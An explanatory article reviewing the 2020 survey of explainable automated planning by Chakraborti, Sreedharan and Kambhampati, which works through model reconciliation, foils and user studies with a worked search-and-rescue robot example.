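# The 2020 survey of explainable automated planning by Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati

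## The survey and the planning problem it starts from

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that computes a course of action for reaching a goal, given a description of the world and the available actions. A planner might work out an underwater vehicle's inspection round or the order in which a robot should visit the rooms of a building. Explainable AI planning (XAIP) is research on making planners' decisions understandable to people. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) surveys this research and sorts it by what an explanation is about: the planning algorithm, the model of the task, or the plan.

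Tathagata Chakraborti was at IBM Research AI at the time, and Sarath Sreedharan and Subbarao Kambhampati were at Arizona State University. They wrote for newcomers to planning who wanted to know what explanations are for, and for established researchers who wanted perspective on a field that had grown quickly. The survey appeared in the proceedings of IJCAI, a large general conference on AI. According to the paper's bibliographic record, the conference was due to meet in Yokohama in July 2020 before the pandemic forced a postponement. The three also worked in the field they surveyed, and 25 of the 89 works in the reference list have at least one of them as an author.

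### Why planning needed explanations of its own

In May 2017 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched Explainable AI, a four-year programme that did much to shape the subject. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati overstate slightly when they say it focused at first on tasks like classification, such as naming what is in a picture. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) lists two problem areas: the classification of events in multimedia data and decision policies for autonomous systems. Of the eleven development teams, five worked only on the first, three only on the second and three on both. All eleven worked on machine learning, and David Aha wrote that the programme "could have been called XML rather than XAI" in the abstract of a talk at the first workshop on explainable planning, held by ICAPS (2018), the main planning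 conference.

A planner outputs a sequence of actions, which raises questions that a classifier's single answer does not. Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026), in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, give the example of feature attribution, a technique for identifying which parts of an input influenced a neural network's output. Applied to an agent, it may show which features led to a particular action, but not how that action serves the agent's goal twenty steps later. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati add that the constraints on a plan can be too complex for a person to work through, and that users have their own expectations and understanding of the task. They also point out that in a long collaboration, someone may need to trace where a decision came from after the world has changed. Finally, people ask each other for reasons when a task involves reasoning, but rarely when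 it involves perception, such as recognising a cat.

Planning also has an advantage, which Fox, Long and Magazzeni set out in *Explainable Planning* (2017), effectively a roadmap for the field. Their argument rests on a habit of planning researchers, summed up in McDermott's maxim that a model of the task should contain "axioms, not advice". The model states what each action requires and changes, with no hints about how to search for a plan. So a person who knows the building, or the power grid, can read the model without knowing how the planner works. The call for the ICAPS workshop (2019) went further and described model-based approaches as "arguably better suited" to explanation than the learning-based approaches on which most explainable AI had concentrated.

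Fox and colleagues listed six questions that a planner should be able to answer. Three are about the choices in a plan: why did you do that, why didn't you do something else, and why is your way cheaper, safer or more efficient than mine? The fourth is why something can't be done. The last two come up while a plan is running: why do I need to replan at this point, and why don't I need to?

They tried some of these on a competition problem with two planetary rovers. The planner's first plan took about 53 time units and used Rover0 to collect a rock sample. To find out why it had not used Rover1, they took that action away from Rover0 and ran the planner again. The new plan took about 63 units and had Rover1 do everything, which showed that leaving out Rover0 makes the plan worse. Fox and colleagues concede that this answer is not very satisfactory, since the longer plan does not show why Rover0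 has nothing else to do. The reason was in the problem specification, where Rover0 cannot reach the soil sample and only Rover1 carries the camera for the required image. A user may well want to know what makes the alternative plan worse, which is a different kind of answer from the worse plan itself.

### The preprint and the published version

The survey exists in two versions. The preprint of February 2020 has 67 references, and the published version has nine pages and 89 references. In the preprint, the authors justify their focus on planning by the limits of "a six page survey", and the caption of one table still contains a note for the reviewers about citation style. Fox, Long and Magazzeni's roadmap is one of the references added in the published version, which cites it in a footnote about the more specific questions that users ask.

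Other additions cover agents built around explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, and more work on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. In a new closing passage on communication, the authors acknowledge that they have dealt mostly with the content of explanations and hardly at all with how it reaches the user, whether in natural language, graphics or mixed-reality displays. They call explainable planning and the design of user experience inseparable. Where the preprint has "authors posit" about the 2017 paper that introduced model reconciliation (changing the user's picture of the task until the plan makes sense in it), the published text has "we posit", which makes clear that the survey's authors also worked on that paper. The classification stayed the same, and the published version is authoritative.

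### The planning problem

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati define a planning problem, Π, by a transition function:

δ : actions × states → states × real numbers

Given an action and the current state of the world, the function returns the next state and the cost of getting there. A planning algorithm, A, then solves the problem subject to some required property τ (the Greek letter tau), and returns a solution π:

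A : Π × τ ↦ π

The solution can be a plan or a policy. A plan is a sequence of actions ⟨a₁, a₂, …, aₙ⟩ that leads from the current state to the goal, and its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions. A policy specifies an action for every possible state. The property τ is the standard that the solution has to meet. Soundness requires only that the plan reaches the goal, while optimality also requires that no other plan reaches it at a lower cost. The definition is deliberately loose because particular branches of planning have their own, more detailed accounts of states and actions, and a survey of all of them needs a definition they share.

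Suppose a robot in a damaged building has to get from point A (unrelated to the algorithm A) to point C. It can go through B, at a cost of 2 + 4 = 6, or through D, at a cost of 3 + 5 = 8. A direct corridor would cost only 3, but rubble blocks it and its fire door is locked. Either obstacle alone would stop the robot. The user supervising the robot knows the costs but doesn't know about either obstacle. The user also doesn't know that the light in a storeroom is out, which doesn't affect any route.

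| Route from A to C | In the robot's planning model | In the user's mental model |
|---|---|---|
| Through B | 6 | 6 |
| Through D | 8 | 8 |
| Direct corridor | Impassable | 3 |

The planner returns the route through B if τ is optimality, but could equally well return the route through D if τ is only soundness. The user, reasoning correctly from an outdated map, expects the robot to take the corridor but sees it take a route with twice the cost.

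The example simplifies the search-and-rescue setting that Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) used for their user studies in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. In that setting, a robot works inside a building after a disaster while a human commander directs it from outside, using a map that may be inaccurate because of collapsed walls and doors. In both the study and the example, the robot and the human agree about the goal and what the actions do, and differ only about the initial state of the world. In practice, they may also disagree because the robot has lost a capability or acquired a different goal.

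### Questions, foils and answers

In the survey, an explanation begins with a question from the explainee, the person receiving it. The question is either "Why π?" or "Why not π′?", where π′ is a foil, the alternative the questioner has in mind. The term "foil" comes from Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of what philosophers and psychologists know about explanation. Miller reports that people ask why an event happened instead of some other event, even when they don't mention the other event.

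Users can spell out the foil to different degrees. A user who asks "Why not take the corridor?" names a complete rival plan, so the foil is explicit. A user who asks "Why doesn't the robot go to D?" gives only a partial foil, because the question specifies one action and so covers every plan that contains it. "Why this route?" leaves the foil implicit, and Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati read it as a comparison with all other plans. That reading is mathematically convenient but perhaps broader than the user intends. The supervisor who asks "Why this route?" is very probably comparing it only with the corridor, not with the route through D. Fox and colleagues had made much the same point about their first question, noting that in a short plan "why did you do A?" tends to mean "I would have done B".

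A good explanation must let the explainee work out that A, given Π and τ, yields π. It must also let them verify either that A does not yield the foil π′ under the same conditions, or that it does but π′ is no better than π by whatever measure applies, such as cost or preference. A does not yield a plan through the corridor, because the robot cannot pass the rubble. Whether it yields the route through D depends on τ. If τ is optimality, A does not yield that route. If τ is soundness, the route is a legitimate solution, and the explanation must compare its cost of 8 with π's cost of 6.

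The exchange continues until the explainee is satisfied. This is a weaker condition than the test, since a person can be satisfied without verifying anything. A person can also verify everything and still want to know more.

### Three explainees

Who is asking matters as much as what they ask. Zhou and Danks (2020), in *Different "Intelligibility" for Different Folks*, whom the survey cites on this point, argue that there is no single kind of intelligibility, only different kinds for different people and uses. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati distinguish three explainees:

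- The end user works with the planner or has to live with its plans, like the supervisor in the example or someone who makes decisions with a planner's help.
- The domain designer builds the planning model. In the example this is whoever entered the passages, the doors and their costs.
- The algorithm designer develops the planning algorithm, for instance by improving the way it searches.

The domain designer and the algorithm designer may have no expertise in common. For example, a designer of automated conversation systems can write a planning model without knowing anything about search. The survey therefore assigns explanations of the algorithm to the algorithm designer alone. It assigns explanations drawn from the planning model mainly to the end user, and some of them to the domain designer as well.

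### Properties for comparing explanations

The survey compares explanations using three properties taken from Miller. A social explanation takes account of what the explainee expects. Telling the supervisor about the rubble is social because it requires the robot's system to model the supervisor as unaware of it. A selective explanation gives only part of what could be said, and here it leaves out the storeroom light. A contrastive explanation distinguishes the actual plan from the foil, here by giving a reason that rules out the corridor but not the route through B.

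The survey's list omits one of Miller's four major findings, that probabilities "probably don't matter": people find a statistical generalisation unsatisfying as an explanation unless it comes with a cause. The omission does no harm in a world as predictable as the example, but the survey also covers planning under uncertainty, including one method that justifies an action by how often it would lead to high-value states. Miller's finding gives some reason to doubt that this would satisfy users.

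Two more distinctions come from explainable AI in general. A local explanation deals with a particular decision, such as today's route, while a global one deals with the whole model, such as how the building's layout limits every route through it. An explanation can also be abstract, using a simplified model because the full one would be too much for the explainee, such as a map that shows corridors but not individual doors. The survey's summary table shows which works have each property and which include a study with users.

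### What the survey leaves out

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati restrict themselves to explaining a plan as the solution of a given planning problem. This excludes explicable plans, which a planner chooses to match the user's expectations so that no explanation is necessary. For these they refer readers to *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018), which defines explicability as the degree to which a plan matches what an observer expects, given a known goal. Its example is a robot on a grid with its arm sticking out. The observer expects the robot to go straight to the goal. The robot may prefer a detour because its arm might hit a wall, but to the observer the detour looks like a worse path. In the damaged building, the planner cannot use this approach because the robot cannot take the route the user expects. The same restriction excludes work on redesigning an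 environment so that robots in it behave more predictably.

The survey also excludes the choice of goals and plans that fail because the world contains things missing from the model. It leaves out execution too, citing *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (Langley, Meadows and colleagues, 2017) as an example of such work. This makes the survey narrower than the 2017 roadmap, whose two questions about replanning both arise during execution. Some excluded topics still appear. The published version mentions a method for finding the most likely reason a plan failed, and the closing remarks return to explicable plans when discussing work on agents that consider the need to explain themselves while they are still planning.

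Within these limits, three parts of the definition A : Π × τ ↦ π can be explained. An algorithm-based explanation shows how the algorithm A reached its result, including which routes it examined and in what order. A model-based explanation points to facts in the problem Π, such as the rubble in the corridor, from which the plan follows, regardless of which algorithm found it. A plan-based explanation describes or summarises the plan π. This is hardly worth doing for a two-step route but is necessary for a plan with several hundred steps.

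## Explanations drawn from the planning model

Most research on explaining plans draws on the planning model, and Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati give two reasons why. Anyone who has the model can check what a plan achieves and its cost without knowing which algorithm found it. End users also tend to care more about the task than about the search, and since these explanations don't depend on the algorithm, developers can offer them as a service that works with many planners.

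Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati trace a user's confusion to two causes. The user may be unable to compute as much as the planner, as would happen to a supervisor with an accurate map of five hundred rooms. Inference reconciliation addresses this by helping the user see that the plan follows from the model. The user may also have a different model of the task from the planner's, which is the only problem for the supervisor in the damaged building. Model reconciliation addresses this by correcting the user's mental model.

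The survey groups most work on inference reconciliation under four questions a user might ask. For these questions, the supervisor is assumed to have the same correct map as the robot.

### "Why is this action in the plan?"

The usual way to explain why an action is in a plan is to follow causal links. A causal link connects an action to a later one that needs its effect, and a chain of links leads from the action to the goal. For example, the robot goes from A to B because its next move, which ends at C, has to start at B. The explanation consists of the preconditions and effects along the chain, which are a small part of the model. Planning researchers were using this kind of information around 1990 to adapt old plans to new problems. Bercher and colleagues (2014), whom the survey cites, used it to explain plans for assembling a home theatre.

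A causal chain shows that an action contributes to the goal, but not that the action was a good choice. The move from A to D has an equally sound chain in the plan that goes through D.

### "Why not this other plan?"

One way to answer is to produce the alternative plan and compare it with the original. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, turn the user's question into a constraint, add it to the planning model and run the planner again. If the supervisor asks why the robot doesn't go to D, the constraint is that the plan must include the move from A to D. The best plan that satisfies it costs 8, against 6 for the original, because each leg through D costs 1 more than the corresponding leg through B. The supervisor can then add more constraints until satisfied or until there seems to be no point in continuing.

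The new plan may be better than the old one, since planners working under time limits don't always find the best plan. Krarup and colleagues think the system should then acknowledge this and explain why the new plan is better. If the supervisor insists on the corridor, no plan exists, and their system reports the failure without explaining it.

Eifler and colleagues (2020), also covered in the survey, instead ask users to define yes-or-no properties of plans and compute which properties exclude each other. In the building, "passes through D" excludes "costs at most 7", so the answer to "Why doesn't the plan pass through D?" is that every plan through D costs more than 7. If τ is soundness, a single replanned route through D would not establish this, because the planner might have missed a cheaper one.

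Krarup and colleagues also studied what people ask about plans by showing 15 people from outside the field three animated plans: a family crossing a river, a delivery of six packages by truck and plane, and a robot arranging objects on a grid. The participants watched each animation until they had no more questions, and asked 168 in total. Of these, 157 were "why" questions, 6 "what" and 5 "how". Six of the "why" questions were unrelated to planning, such as those about the animation. Krarup and colleagues classed the remaining 151, or 89.9% of the total, as both contrastive and local. In the most common type, with 75 questions, participants asked why an action was in the plan rather than left out. In another 35, they asked why the plan used one action at a certain point rather than another, and 24 were about timing or order.

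The instructions for the second and third animations limited participants to questions about decisions in the plan, which favours local questions. The first animation had no such limit, and 65 of its 67 questions were still "why" questions. The evidence that people think in contrasts is weaker. The words "rather than" come from the researchers' categories, and in the largest group, with 75 questions, the alternative is only to leave the action out. The study shows that people want reasons for particular steps, but not that they usually have a rival plan in mind. Krarup and colleagues answer these 75 questions by forbidding the action and replanning, which turns the survey's first question into its second.

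### "Why is this policy optimal?"

This question comes up mostly in Markov decision processes, planning problems where actions have uncertain outcomes and the solution is a policy. Some of the answers in the survey are about expected outcomes. Khan and colleagues (2009) report how often an action would lead to high-value states. In their work on academic advising, Dodson and colleagues (2013) show which desirable actions a choice makes possible later, and add precedents from past cases.

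Other answers split the reward into parts that people understand, as Juozapaitis and colleagues (2019) do. Suppose the costs in the building combined time and danger, so that the route through B cost 5 for time and 1 for danger, and the route through D cost 4 for each. The totals would still be 6 and 8, but the supervisor could now see that the robot avoids the faster route through D because it is more dangerous. Sukkerd and colleagues (2020) present this kind of trade-off directly by showing an alternative policy that does better on one objective but worse overall. In this example, going through D would save 1 in time but add 3 in danger.

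### "Why is there no plan?"

If the passages from B to C and from D to C are closed too, the robot can't reach C. The survey describes three kinds of explanation for such cases.

An excuse is a change to the initial facts that would make the problem solvable. Göbelbecker and colleagues (2010) find excuses by treating the search for them as a planning problem. Here the smallest excuses are "if B–C were open" and "if D–C were open". The corridor gives a larger excuse, because the rubble would have to be cleared and the door unlocked. Assigning costs to the changes lets the system prefer some excuses to others.

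An abstraction is a simpler version of the problem that still has no solution. Removing the costs, the storeroom and the passages out of A leaves only the fact that C has three entrances and the robot can't use any of them. Sreedharan and colleagues (2019) also point out an intermediate goal that the robot can't achieve, which helps on a long route because it shows where the attempt fails. The same technique later helped domain designers who couldn't tell why their new model had no solutions.

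A certificate is a proof that a program can check. An inductive certificate (Eriksson et al., 2017) is a set of states that contains the start but not the goal, with no action leading out of the set. For the robot's position, the set {A, B, D} is enough. In a realistic problem the set can be enormous, so certificates are useful to designers and other software but not to end users.

Abstraction can also explain why one plan is worse than another. Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Plan Quality Differences*, remove details from both the original problem and the user's constrained version until the plans for the two are equally good, or as nearly so as possible. The removed details are then a cause of the difference. For example, a delivery may take longer with Truck 2 because it has to take a longer route. The longer route only describes the difference between the plans. If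 ignoring a bridge's weight limit makes the plans equally good, the weight limit causes the difference.

*How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans* (Krarup, Coles and colleagues, 2026) examines whether people explain plans in this way. Twenty participants saw the optimal plan for each of four tasks: a delivery, a satellite taking pictures, a building project and a rover collecting data. For each task, they then answered two questions about why an added constraint made the plan worse or the problem unsolvable. The researchers identified the reason in each answer, removed the matching detail from the formal model and calculated two measures. Convergence is the proportion of the cost difference that disappears. Perturbation is the proportional change in the original plan's cost.

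Suppose B–C and D–C are open again, as in the original building, and the constraint is that the robot must use the corridor. Ignoring both the rubble and the lock makes the constrained problem solvable at a cost of 3. But the best plan for the unconstrained problem then also uses the corridor, so its cost falls from 6 to 3. Convergence is 1, which means the two obstacles fully explain the difference, and perturbation is 0.5. Krarup and colleagues expected people to prefer abstractions with full convergence and no perturbation.

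The researchers found that people do use abstractions to explain differences in plan quality. Participants wrote ordinary sentences, which the researchers translated into changes to a model, so the finding concerns the content of the explanations. The study was designed to explore hypotheses and left confirming them to later work. A companion paper, *Finding Human-Aligned Abstractions Efficiently for Explaining Plan Quality Differences* (Krarup, Coles and colleagues, 2026), uses the results to direct a program's search towards the kinds of abstraction that people choose.

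### Model reconciliation

None of this helps the supervisor whose reasoning is already sound but whose map is outdated. Chakraborti and colleagues addressed this case in their 2017 paper on model reconciliation.

Let Π be the robot's model and Πᴴ the user's mental model. Γ(Π) is the set of individual facts that make up a model: what is true at the start, what the goal is, and what each action requires, changes and costs. C(π, Π) is the cost of plan π in model Π, and is infinite if the plan doesn't work there. C*(Π) is the cost of the cheapest plan in Π. The robot's plan is optimal in its own model, so C(π, Π) = C*(Π). An explanation is a set of changes that turns Πᴴ into an updated model Π̂, under two conditions:

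- Each change agrees with the robot's model, so the explanation adds only facts that are in Γ(Π) and removes only facts that are not.
- The plan is optimal in the updated model: C(π, Π̂) = C*(Π̂).

A minimal explanation satisfies both conditions with the smallest possible |Γ(Π̂) Δ Γ(Πᴴ)|, the number of facts that are in one set but not the other. The 2017 paper also allows weaker explanations, which only bring the plan closer to being optimal, and calls explanations that meet the second condition "complete".

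*The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* and its preprint, *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), both print the minimality condition as min |Π Δ Πᴴ|. The first Π should be the updated model Π̂. Π and Πᴴ are both fixed, so the printed expression leaves nothing to minimise. Its value is the size of what Chakraborti and colleagues call a model patch explanation, which tells the user about every difference between the two models. The survey's prose correctly describes the explanation as the difference between an "intermediate model" and the mental model.

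In the damaged building, the two models differ in three facts: the rubble, the locked door and the storeroom light.

| The robot tells the user about | Changes | Cheapest route in the updated mental model | Is the route through B optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | Corridor, 3 | No |
| The storeroom light | 1 | Corridor, 3 | No |
| The rubble | 1 | Through B, 6 | Yes |
| The locked door | 1 | Through B, 6 | Yes |
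| All three | 3 | Through B, 6 | Yes |

There are therefore two minimal explanations, each consisting of one fact. The definition doesn't specify which to use, and this is one of the problems the survey left open. Either explanation justifies the plan without fully describing the corridor. A supervisor who hears only about the rubble might send a crew to clear it and then discover the locked door.

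A minimal explanation can also stop working when the user learns something else. Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves. Tucking in the arm also lowers the torso, but the user knows none of this. To justify the tuck, the robot only needs to say that moving requires a tucked arm. If the user later learns that moving also requires a lowered torso, the plan seems to lack a step. A monotonic explanation avoids this by including enough facts to keep the plan optimal whatever other differences the user discovers. Here, the robot would explain that tucking lowers the torso and that moving requires a lowered torso.

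Minimal explanations leave out more in some tasks than in others. In tests on standard planning problems, the researchers randomly deleted parts of the action descriptions to create the user's model. With ten differences between the models, minimal explanations needed two or three changes in a block-stacking task and one or two in a rover task. In a logistics task with five differences, they needed four or five.

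### The 2019 user study

Chakraborti and colleagues tested these explanations on people in two search-and-rescue experiments that used the same 12 maps. In the first, participants played the robot and explained its plans by annotating a teammate's outdated map. Twelve participants who had to convince the teammate that each plan was correct and optimal mostly marked every difference between the maps. Another ten, who had to do the same with as little information as possible, mostly gave minimal explanations.

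The instructions asked for map annotations, so the experiment can't show that people would choose to explain plans through differences between models. Participants mostly agreed that the map updates were necessary but were less sure they were sufficient. Many added written comments, some of which compared the costs of alternative routes.

In the second experiment, 27 participants played the commander. They saw the robot's plan on a map that might be out of date, and had to judge whether the plan was optimal or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. Participants who asked for an explanation were, in the authors' words, "overwhelmingly able to identify the correct choice", and most of them strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown during the study.

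The theory was less successful at predicting when people would want an explanation. Participants didn't ask for one about 40% of the time when the plan was suboptimal on their own map, and did ask about a third of the time when it was optimal. The 2018 preprint by Chakraborti and colleagues bases the first figure on 382 cases, which seems inconsistent with 27 people judging 12 maps each, or 324 judgements in all. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute the needless requests partly to the scoring, which encouraged caution. They say the missing requests were most probably due to people's limited ability to work out the best route.

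If they are right, the two causes of confusion are hard to separate. The definition of model reconciliation assumes that the user can find the optimal plan in any model, and a user who can't do this won't notice that the robot's plan looks wrong. *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2021) suggests relaxing the second condition so that the plan only has to be close to optimal. *Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati) takes another approach and simplifies the model for the user.

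### When the mental model is unknown

A more basic objection is that the robot rarely knows what the user believes. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that a system would have to learn the user's model, but they took the model as given to concentrate on generating explanations. This is reasonable in search and rescue, where everyone starts with the same blueprint. For robots that help disabled people at home, Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, call this assumption "not realistic", because users would have to spell out everything they believe. Sreedharan and colleagues write that there is "no PDDL inside the human's head" (PDDL is the standard language for planning models), and stress that the mental model is only the robot's approximation.

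One approach is to consider a set of possible mental models and find an explanation that works for all of them. Suppose the supervisor may or may not believe that the passage from A to B has collapsed. If the robot mentions the rubble and adds that this passage is open, the route through B is optimal in either model. The supervisor may hear something they already know, and the method fails if their real beliefs aren't in the set. Some of the work in the survey uses the foil in the supervisor's question to estimate the mental model, since someone who asks "Why not take the corridor?" evidently thinks the corridor is passable.

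Tang, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025), in *Model Reconciliation via Cost-Optimal Explanations in Probabilistic Logic Programming*, object that such methods still treat each possible user as certain of their beliefs, when a supervisor might, for example, think it 70% likely that the corridor is clear. In their method, both the user and the system can attach probabilities to facts, and an explanation can change a probability as well as add a fact.

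Another reply is to do without an explicit mental model. Sreedharan and colleagues (2019), in work that the survey calls model-free model reconciliation, train a program to predict whether a person given certain information would find a step in the plan understandable. The program then guides the search for what to tell the user. It learns what satisfies people rather than what is true, so this is one way a system could come to give false explanations.

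Besch and colleagues infer the difference between the models from the user's question. Their robot is an arm mounted on a wheelchair. When a user asks why it can't grasp the "greenish cup", a language model matches the phrase to the robot's own names for objects. It then checks whether the robot knows this kind of object, whether the action is possible, whether the robot has located the object and whether a precondition is missing. The explanation comes from the first check that accounts for the disagreement. The user can also correct the robot, for example by saying that a drawer it believes to be open is closed. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (Moorman, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) had proposed a similar two-way exchange, in which neither side has to start with a complete model. It also set out a plan for testing the exchange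 on people.

Besch and colleagues ran 40 test episodes three times each. The system was right every time when the robot hadn't located an object, and 79% of the time when a precondition was missing. The 79% rose to 92% when the language model was given a glossary of unusual names, such as the product name under which the robot had stored a kitchen cabinet. One of the authors and the same language model graded the answers, and the team has yet to run a user study. The system's task is also easier than that of the 2017 method, because it explains why the robot can't perform a single action and doesn't have to show that a plan is optimal. It could tell the supervisor why the robot can't enter the corridor, but not why the robot goes through B instead of D.

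## Explanations of the algorithm and the plan, and later use of the classification

An algorithm-based explanation shows how the robot's planner got from the map to the route through B. The programmer who wrote the planner may need that explanation, but the supervisor in the damaged building needs to hear about rubble and locked doors.

### Showing how the algorithm works

Suppose the planner uses uniform-cost search. It keeps a list of the places it has found a route to and repeatedly expands the one with the lowest-cost route, which means calculating the cost of continuing from there to each neighbouring place. It stops when it expands the goal.

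| Place expanded | Cost from A | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | B costs 2, D costs 3 |
| B | 2 | C costs 6 through B |
| D | 3 | C costs 8 through D, so 6 remains the best |
| C | 6 | The search stops and returns the route through B |

The search has to expand D even though it has already found a way to C, because the route through D might have a lower cost. A programmer could easily make the mistake of stopping the search as soon as it finds C. In this building, the planner would still return the right route. But if the passage from D to C cost 2 instead of 5, the best route would go through D at a total cost of 5, and the faulty planner would still choose the route through B. A developer can spot the mistake even in the original building by looking at the search, because D is missing from the expanded places, but can't spot it from the plan alone.

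The supervisor learns much less from the same table. It leaves out the corridor because the search only considers moves the robot can make, and it doesn't show why the corridor is missing. The order of expansion also depends on the algorithm. A cheapest-first search that works backwards from the goal expands C, B, D and then A, and finds the same route.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati give Web Planner (Magnaguagno and colleagues, 2017) as an example of a debugging aid. It interactively displays the search tree, the branching record of everything the search has tried. Its subtitle begins "A Tool to Develop Classical Planning Domains", which suggests that domain designers can use it too, although the survey assigns algorithm-based explanations to algorithm designers alone. Baier and colleagues say such displays are still rare.

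Users can also benefit from a search tree without having to read it. *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic* (2024) describes a system for Monte Carlo tree search, in which a planner chooses an action by simulating many possible futures. The system answers questions by checking logical statements against the branches of the tree, and does extra computation for branches the planner has barely explored.

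Most of the survey's other algorithm-based examples come from deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network learns a policy from rewards. Greydanus and colleagues (2018) explain the choices of game-playing networks with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. To make a map, they disturb one part of the image at a time and measure how much the output changes. Suppose a network steered the robot using a camera. If covering the rubble in the image made the network choose the corridor instead of B, the map would highlight the rubble. A developer could check whether the network was reacting to the rubble or to a shadow next to it.

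Saliency maps also need to be tested. Atrey and colleagues (2020) examined their reliability by altering the images, in a paper called *Exploratory Not Explanatory* that Saulières (2026) cites in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*.

Koul and colleagues (2019) summarise a network with a memory by turning it into a Moore machine. This machine has a limited number of internal states, an action for each state, and rules for changing state when a new observation arrives. A machine for the robot's route would need only three states (go to B, go to C, and stop), so a developer could trace every decision by hand.

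The published survey adds algorithms designed from the start to produce explanations. These include methods that split the reward into parts such as time and danger, because a learning system can report the parts separately only if it has learned a separate value for each.

### Describing the plan

A plan-based explanation describes what the planner produced, for example by putting the plan into words. Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso (2016) did this for a robot's routes, with settings for how abstract and how specific the description should be and which part of the route it should cover.

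*PlanVerb* (2022), by Canal, Krivić and colleagues, extended the method to other planning tasks. Someone first has to tag each action in the planning model with a verb, a subject and any other parts of the sentence. The program can then describe the whole plan, a range of steps, or only the steps that involve a certain object. Another setting controls how many reasons it includes, for example, that the robot goes to B so that it can go on to C. These reasons come from causal links, so the description includes some model-based explanation. In a survey of 42 people, Canal and colleagues found that participants could read the descriptions and that the reasons helped them answer questions about the plan.

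*PlanVerb* also shortens plans by merging repeated actions. It would turn the robot's two moves into "The robot goes from A to C through B", or, at the most abstract setting, "The robot goes from A to C". The second sentence is true but would mislead the supervisor, who expects the robot to take the corridor and would not learn otherwise from it. Whether a detail is safe to leave out depends on what the reader already believes, which is the problem that model reconciliation addresses.

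A policy is harder to describe than a plan because it covers every possible state. If a robot's state consists of its position (A, B, C or D) and whether the storeroom light is on, there are eight states. Topin and Veloso (2019) remove features that matter little to the policy. If the light matters little, removing it leaves four states. Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2020) shorten the description by extracting subgoals, so a long journey might become "reach the stairs, then the second floor, then C". Lage and colleagues (2019) show users only part of the behaviour, which they choose using models of how people infer the rest.

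Users can also ask about a policy directly. Hayes and Shah (2017) answer questions such as "When do you go to D?" using features the user has specified. If the policy covered the possibility that the passage from B to C is closed, the answer might be "When I am at A and that passage is closed." Kim and colleagues (2019) look for statements that are true of one set of plans and false of another. For example, "The robot never enters D" would distinguish the robot's route from the one through D.

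Chakraborti and colleagues (2019) use model reconciliation to summarise plans. They start with an empty mental model, as if the user knew nothing about the task, and look for the smallest set of causal links that justifies every action. The robot's plan needs two links. The first move takes the robot to B, where the second move has to start, and the second takes it to C, the goal. The summary leaves out the costs, D, the rubble and the storeroom light. It is a good summary for a newcomer, but the supervisor can't learn from it why the robot avoids the corridor.

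The survey's section on plans also includes work by Sohrabi and colleagues (2011) and Meadows and colleagues (2013), who use a plan to explain observations, whereas the other work explains the plan itself. For example, if a sensor registers the robot at B, the plan to reach C through B explains why it is there.

### Overlaps between the classes

The summary table in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* lists six works as algorithm-based, and five of them also appear in another class.

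| Work listed as algorithm-based | What it provides | Other class |
|---|---|---|
| Magnaguagno and colleagues | Search-tree display | None |
| Greydanus and colleagues | Saliency maps | Model-based |
| Huber and André | More selective saliency maps | Model-based |
| Juozapaitis and colleagues | Rewards split into parts | Model-based |
| Anderson and colleagues | Rewards split into parts, tested on people | Model-based |
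| Koul and colleagues | Finite-state machine | Plan-based |

One paper can offer several kinds of explanation, so a double entry in the table isn't necessarily a mistake. But all five of these papers are about reinforcement learning, which suggests a more general difficulty. The definition A : Π × τ ↦ π separates the algorithm from its solution. This is easy with a search planner, because the search ends and returns a plan. In reinforcement learning, A is the training procedure and the trained network is the policy π. Koul and colleagues' machine describes the trained network, which makes it plan-based. But the network also computes each action from what it observes, so the machine also shows how an algorithm reaches its decisions. The same argument would make saliency maps plan-based, but the table doesn't list them there.

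Juozapaitis and colleagues' work is in two classes for another reason. The explanation is about rewards, which are part of the model, but producing it requires a special learning algorithm, so one class describes the explanation's content and the other its source. The survey's clearest distinction still holds, since the rubble explains the robot's route whichever search algorithm found it.

The preprint's table lists no algorithm-based or plan-based work under "global". Krarup and colleagues, however, say that algorithm-based explanations are typically global, because an explanation of how the planner works goes beyond any one decision. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati use the word differently. They distinguish explanations of a given plan from explanations of the model in general, so they count even a summary of an entire policy as local. The table also lists no plan-based work under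 "contrastive", although Kim and colleagues' paper has "Contrastive Explanations" in its title.

### Gaps in the table of explainees

A second table in the survey matches explanations to explainees, but it has no column for plan-based explanation, so readers have to guess which explainees it is for. Participants in Canal and colleagues' survey evidently found such explanations useful. *Encoding Compositionality in Classical Planning Solutions* (2021), a paper on ways of representing plans, cites the 2020 survey for the claim that model-based representations are typically more relevant to end users than either of the other kinds. The 2020 survey calls model-based explanations more useful to end users, but it never compares them with plan-based ones.

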